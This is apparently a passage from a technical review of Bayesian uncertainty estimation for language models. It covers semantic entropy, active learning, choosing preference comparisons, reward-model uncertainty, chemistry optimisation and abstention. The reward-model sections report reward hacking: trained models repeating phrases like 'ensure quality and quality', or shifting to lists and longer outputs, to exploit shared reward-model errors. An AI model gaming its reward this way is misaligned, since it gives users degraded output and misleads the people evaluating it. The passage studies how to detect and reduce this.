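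The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation by using a Bayesian estimate of the entropy that needs fewer samples, but this estimate captures uncertainty about the distribution of meanings, not about the network's weights. Other successors replace the strict groups with degrees of similarity, or predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states.

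Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between samples. If the model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, the entropy is zero and the error is missed. A posterior over the weights could catch it if other plausible weights made "Canberra" more likely, but a posterior over only an adapter's weights would still miss errors inherited from the pretrained model. Semantic entropy is also high for a request such as "Name a city in the UK", where many answers are right and the mutual information between the answer and the weights can be zero.

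### Adding weight samples at equal cost

The obvious experiment is to compare the semantic entropy of several answers from one model with that of the same number of answers, each generated with a different weight sample. Few published studies do this. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) has a suitable design, which samples five answers from one model and generates one answer from each of five LoRA adapters. The adapters' answers use the most probable token at each step, so any differences among them come from the weights. However, the adapters require extra training.

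In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by adding random noise to the activations in the upper layers of Llama-2-7B-chat. They drew ten answers to each GSM8K question with and without the noise. The answers are numbers, so they computed the entropy of the final answers without grouping them by meaning. With the noise, the AUROC for detecting a wrong majority answer rose from 0.716 to 0.761, and accuracy stayed at about 24%.

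This is good evidence that perturbing the network can improve detection without more samples. It is weaker evidence that the improvement is Bayesian, since the noise is uniform, never negative, and scaled by hand. Both runs also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, so part of the gain may come simply from more varied answers. In a separate check, the entropy from noise alone correlated at 0.58 with the entropy from ordinary sampling, so the two signals only partly overlap.

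Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, report larger gains from an ensemble of LoRA adapters. They keep the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gives each answer, which preserves the disagreement that averaging would hide. At the same share of questions answered, accuracy was up to 19 points higher than with semantic entropy or Laplace-LoRA on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and up to 9.5 points higher on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. But the method also changes how the model generates candidate answers and chooses between them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using several sets of weights.

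## Tests by decisions: choosing data, scoring answers and abstaining

A model can have a perfect ECE by giving every answer the same confidence. Such a model doesn't help someone decide which questions to label next, which of several answers to use, or when to abstain. These decisions depend on how uncertainty varies between cases, which a posterior might capture and a single temperature mostly can't. So far the best results come from choosing data to label. Results for scoring answers are mixed, and abstention has had little testing with Bayesian adapters.

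### Equal entropy, different value

Suppose two equally probable weight settings answer two yes/no questions. On an ambiguous question they agree, and on an unfamiliar one they don't:

| | Ambiguous question | Unfamiliar question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes", setting 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "yes", setting 2 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Averaged probability | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.61 | 0.61 |
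| Mutual information with the weights | 0 | 0.17 |
| Averaged probability after scaling with $T=2$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Labelling the unfamiliar question helps identify the right setting. An answer of "yes" raises the probability of setting 1 from 0.50 to 0.68, and "no" lowers it to 0.08. Labelling the ambiguous question gives no information about the setting. The two questions have the same entropy at every temperature, so temperature scaling cannot help to choose between them.

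The usual way to choose data using mutual information is Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which selects the questions with the highest mutual information for labeling.

Standard NLL can also fail to show the difference, because it scores one answer at a time. Answers that depend on the same uncertain weights are linked, as the words of a sentence are, and only scoring several answers jointly rewards the model for representing this link.

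### Ten labels per round

Samplawski and colleagues included active learning in their benchmark. They began with ten random questions from SymbolicRegressionQA, the task of matching a plotted curve to its formula. In each round they trained a new adapter on the labels collected so far, scored a random 1,000 of the unlabelled questions and labelled the ten with the highest scores. They used BALD as the score for the Bayesian methods and entropy for the ordinary adapter, with or without weight decay or temperature scaling.

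Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had better NLL than the point estimates. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA estimates the curvature poorly from so few examples. The methods also ranked differently than on the standard question sets. ScalaBL did especially well, ensembles and TFB were strong, and BLoB was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout.

This result favours posteriors more than the calibration tests did, but it doesn't show that selecting by disagreement yielded better questions. Each method selected the data and also made the predictions, so a method that resists overfitting would have better NLL even with randomly chosen questions. Overfitting must have been severe, since 1,000 training steps with four questions each amount to 400 passes through the first ten questions. The published description includes no control with randomly selected questions. A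 cleaner test would let each method choose its questions and then train the same ordinary adapter on every set.

Taking the ten questions with the highest scores also ignores overlap between them. Ten similar questions might all have high mutual information, although labelling one would remove most of the uncertainty about the rest.

### Epistemic neural networks

An earlier experiment on BERT did include the missing control. Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, used a network whose output depends on a random index $z$ as well as the input $x$. Variation with $z$ represents epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble is one example, with $z$ as the number of the member. Their own version adds a small network, the epinet, to a single copy of BERT:

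$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\big(h(\phi(x),z)+\lambda\,h^P(\phi(x),z)\big)^\top z .$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is BERT's ordinary output, $\phi(x)$ is its final hidden vector, and $z$ is a draw from a standard Gaussian. The network $h^P$ has fixed random weights, so at first the predictions vary with $z$. Training adjusts $h$ to cancel this variation where labels show what the output should be, but much of it should remain elsewhere. BERT runs once per input and only the epinet runs again for each new $z$, so the method is much faster than an ensemble or dropout. It does not apply Bayes' rule, so the result is not strictly a posterior.

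Osband and colleagues tested it on the classification tasks in GLUE, a set of language-understanding benchmarks. At each step they drew 40 candidate examples and trained on the four with the highest priority. When they prioritised examples by disagreement, the epinet matched BERT's full-data performance with half the labels on average. They gave the baseline an advantage by tuning its settings separately for every training-set size and choosing its best stopping step in hindsight.

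When the epinet trained on randomly chosen examples, it did much worse and on many tasks never reached the baseline, so the extra network alone does not explain the gain. Selecting by entropy also failed to match the baseline on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Osband and colleagues attribute this to selecting ambiguous examples, because the model learns little from their labels. Ensembles and dropout also reduced the number of labels needed when they selected by disagreement, so the gain does not depend on the epinet's design.

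*Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) applies the same design to languages with little labelled text, where saving labels matters most.

### Which answers to show a human rater

Chatbot developers collect preferences by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. The probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

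$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of choosing pairs of responses for a rater to compare. Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of ten small networks scored them using Nano's final hidden vector as input. One method, infomax, chose the pair for which the networks' predictions of the rater's preference varied most. Another, double Thompson sampling, drew two networks at random and paired the responses that each scored highest.

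An example with two ensemble members shows how these methods differ:

| Response | Score from member 1 | Score from member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | −1 | −5 |
| D | −5 | −1 |

Infomax selects C and D because the predicted probability of preferring C is 0.98 for one member and 0.02 for the other. But both members rate A and B above C and D, so comparing C and D is unlikely to help find the best response. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B whenever it draws both members.

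In the experiments, infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the quality that randomly sampled pairs achieved with 30,000. It also clearly beat the best method that used only a point estimate. Yet the ensemble and the point estimate had similar NLL on single comparisons. The ensemble was much better only when several comparisons were scored jointly, so a conventional calibration table would not have shown most of its value.

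However, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated human raters and also evaluated the final responses. Its choices were noisy, with an average probability of 0.62 of giving the same answer twice, but real raters may differ in ways it does not reproduce.

The same research group reported a larger gain in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 simulated comparisons and matched a conventional method that used 200,000. They chose the pair on which 100 small networks disagreed most. Together, these networks added less than 5% to the model's size. Part of the tenfold reduction in comparisons came from updating the language model continually as feedback arrived. A version with continual updates and only a point estimate did much better than the conventional method, though not as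 well as the full method. The paper's headline figure of a thousandfold reduction relies on extrapolating the conventional method's results to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as it had in the experiment.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) takes a simpler approach. It places a Laplace approximation on the reward model's last layer, which has about 512 weights, and uses the approximation to choose the comparisons.

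### Penalising uncertain scores

Developers use a trained reward model to pick the best of many responses or to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Both methods favour high-scoring responses, including those that the reward model overrates. In one example from *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024), a language model trained by reinforcement learning repeatedly wrote "ensure quality and quality". The reward model scored the text 7.1, while a larger model used in place of human judgement scored it −0.9.

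Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model with 70 million weights, which gave each response a Gaussian score with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. They ranked up to 12,500 responses per prompt by $\mu-ks$ or $\mu-ks^2$, where the user sets $k$, and selected the top one. With the ordinary reward model, the quality of the selected response eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. Penalizing uncertainty considerably reduced this decline. An ensemble also beat the single model, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble helped further.

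The gain comes from the penalty, not from averaging over the posterior. A Laplace approximation leaves the mean score unchanged, so ranking by the mean would select the same responses as the original scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the corresponding result for reinforcement learning, where using the posterior mean from a Laplace posterior on the reward model's last layer gives the ordinary training update.

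Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one Bayesian treatment even favours uncertain responses. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original language model. If the probability that a response is "optimal" is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, averaging over a Gaussian score gives an effective score of $\mu+s^2/2\beta$. The opposite sign comes from assuming that an adversary may choose the score's distribution but pays a price for departing from the posterior. With $\beta=2$:

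| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Effective score, Bayesian average | 2.06 | 3.50 |
| Effective score, worst case | 1.94 | 1.50 |

Only the worst-case rule selects A. The same formula approaches the ensemble mean as $\beta$ grows and the lowest member's score as $\beta$ approaches zero, which are two common ways of combining an ensemble. A variance estimate from five members has a relative error of about 71%, so a penalty based on a small ensemble is very noisy.

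Another reason to doubt that the penalty follows from Bayes' rule is that, with a correct prior and likelihood and an exact posterior, the expected true score of the selected response would equal its posterior mean, however many candidates there were. The prior would already have lowered scores that were high by chance. Yang and colleagues' method keeps the trained score as its mean, so it lacks this correction, and the penalty partly makes up for it.

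### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) tested how far ensembles can solve the problem. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about responses selected for a high score, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs.

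On a summarisation task, they used the largest reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries. A still larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an unselected one 85.3% of the time when they used a single model, 87.3% with five models that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. Varying only the fine-tuning therefore gave less than half the gain of using separately pretrained models. This may also limit adapter posteriors, since they all share one pretrained model. Averaging the five scores usually worked about as well as penalising disagreement between them.

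Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the ensemble members shared. About 8% of the responses in a chatbot's preference data were lists, and raters did not favour them, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length on one task, but became short and left out numbers on another that rewarded factual accuracy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the general result that a growing ensemble removes independent errors but converges on any bias its members share.

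Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves responses far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect dropout and epistemic neural networks to have the same weakness because, unlike SNGP, neither measures distance from the training data.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) replaces the posterior with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set the width of its uncertainty intervals. On three preference datasets, giving uncertain scores less influence reduced exploitation of the reward model compared with standard training. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ensembles and Laplace approximations and found that the size of the reward model and the choice of starting model mattered most. Many earlier experiments started from general pretrained models and would probably have gained more by starting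 from one already tuned to score responses.

### Choosing chemistry experiments

A chemist looking for a high-yield reaction can test only a few of many possible conditions. Bayesian optimisation fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses its mean and variance to choose the next experiment. Suppose the best yield so far is 65%. The model predicts a yield of 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points for one set of conditions, and 55% with a standard deviation of 15 points for another. The chance of beating 65% is under 1% for the first and about 25% for the second, so the second is the better experiment despite its lower predicted yield.

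Uncertainty is a reason to try an option here, whereas with reward models it was a reason to avoid one. The two cases differ because running the experiment reveals the true yield, so an overestimate wastes one trial and the result then corrects the model. When the reward model's score is final, nothing corrects an overrated response.

A Gaussian process needs a numerical description of each molecule or reaction, and a language model's hidden vector can provide one. Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery*, tested this on eight chemistry problems with eight language models. They tried both using the hidden vectors unchanged and fine-tuning the models with approximate Bayesian inference. The language models helped only if their training had included chemistry data.

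In *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery*, Ranković and Schwaller (2025) train the language model together with the Gaussian process, a method called GOLLuM. Experimental results then change which reactions have similar vectors, and so how much each result reduces uncertainty about other reactions. This addresses a weakness of fixed features, which may place two reactions close together because their descriptions use similar words.

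Language-model features should be compared with an ordinary Gaussian process on standard chemical descriptors, which already supplies a posterior. According to *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), these features are less compelling when that baseline needs no more experiments than they do. The review also describes BO-ICL, which puts past results in the prompt of an unmodified language model and has it predict new results with uncertainty estimates. BO-ICL matched or beat Gaussian processes on several benchmarks, and in live experiments it found near-optimal catalysts within 6 rounds from a pool of 3,700 and within 10 from a pool of 360,000. Choosing experiments well therefore doesn't always require a posterior over the model's weights.

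### Abstaining

A model that may decline to answer should be judged by its accuracy at a fixed coverage, which is the share of questions it answers. Otherwise, any model can look accurate by answering only the few easiest questions.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and an abstention scores 0. Answering is then worthwhile only above a confidence of 0.8. Three models each give the right answer to 140 of 200 questions when forced to answer them all, but they differ in confidence:

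| Confidence | Answered | Right | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on every question | 200 | 140 | 60 | −100 |
| 0.70 on every question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 on half, 0.55 on half, both calibrated | 100 | 85 | 15 | 25 |

Temperature scaling can turn the first model into the second, which avoids a large loss, but it cannot produce the third because it cannot separate easier questions from harder ones. At 50% coverage the third model is 85% accurate, while the other two can only select questions at random and are 70% accurate. For two-option questions, temperature scaling does not change accuracy at any fixed coverage, so this measure isolates what a posterior adds.

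A model should decide whether to abstain using its averaged confidence, which reflects both ambiguity in the question and the model's unfamiliarity with it, because ambiguous and unfamiliar questions are equally risky to answer. Mutual information is a worse score for this decision, but it is more useful for deciding what to do next. A human expert can probably answer a question that is merely unfamiliar to the model, but may do no better on an ambiguous one.

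*RewardUQ* comes close to measuring abstention for reward models. It gives each response an interval of plausible scores and counts a comparison as confident only if the two intervals do not overlap. If 54% of comparisons are confident and right, and 6% are confident and wrong, coverage is 60% and accuracy on the confident comparisons is 90%. But the user chooses the width of the intervals, and each method reaches a different coverage, so ranking the methods fairly would require adjusting the widths until the coverages matched.

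The main benchmark for Bayesian adapters on multiple-choice questions does not report accuracy at fixed coverage. Computing it would require only the saved probabilities for each test question, with no new training. The closest result is Manchingal and colleagues' comparison of free-form answers at equal coverage.
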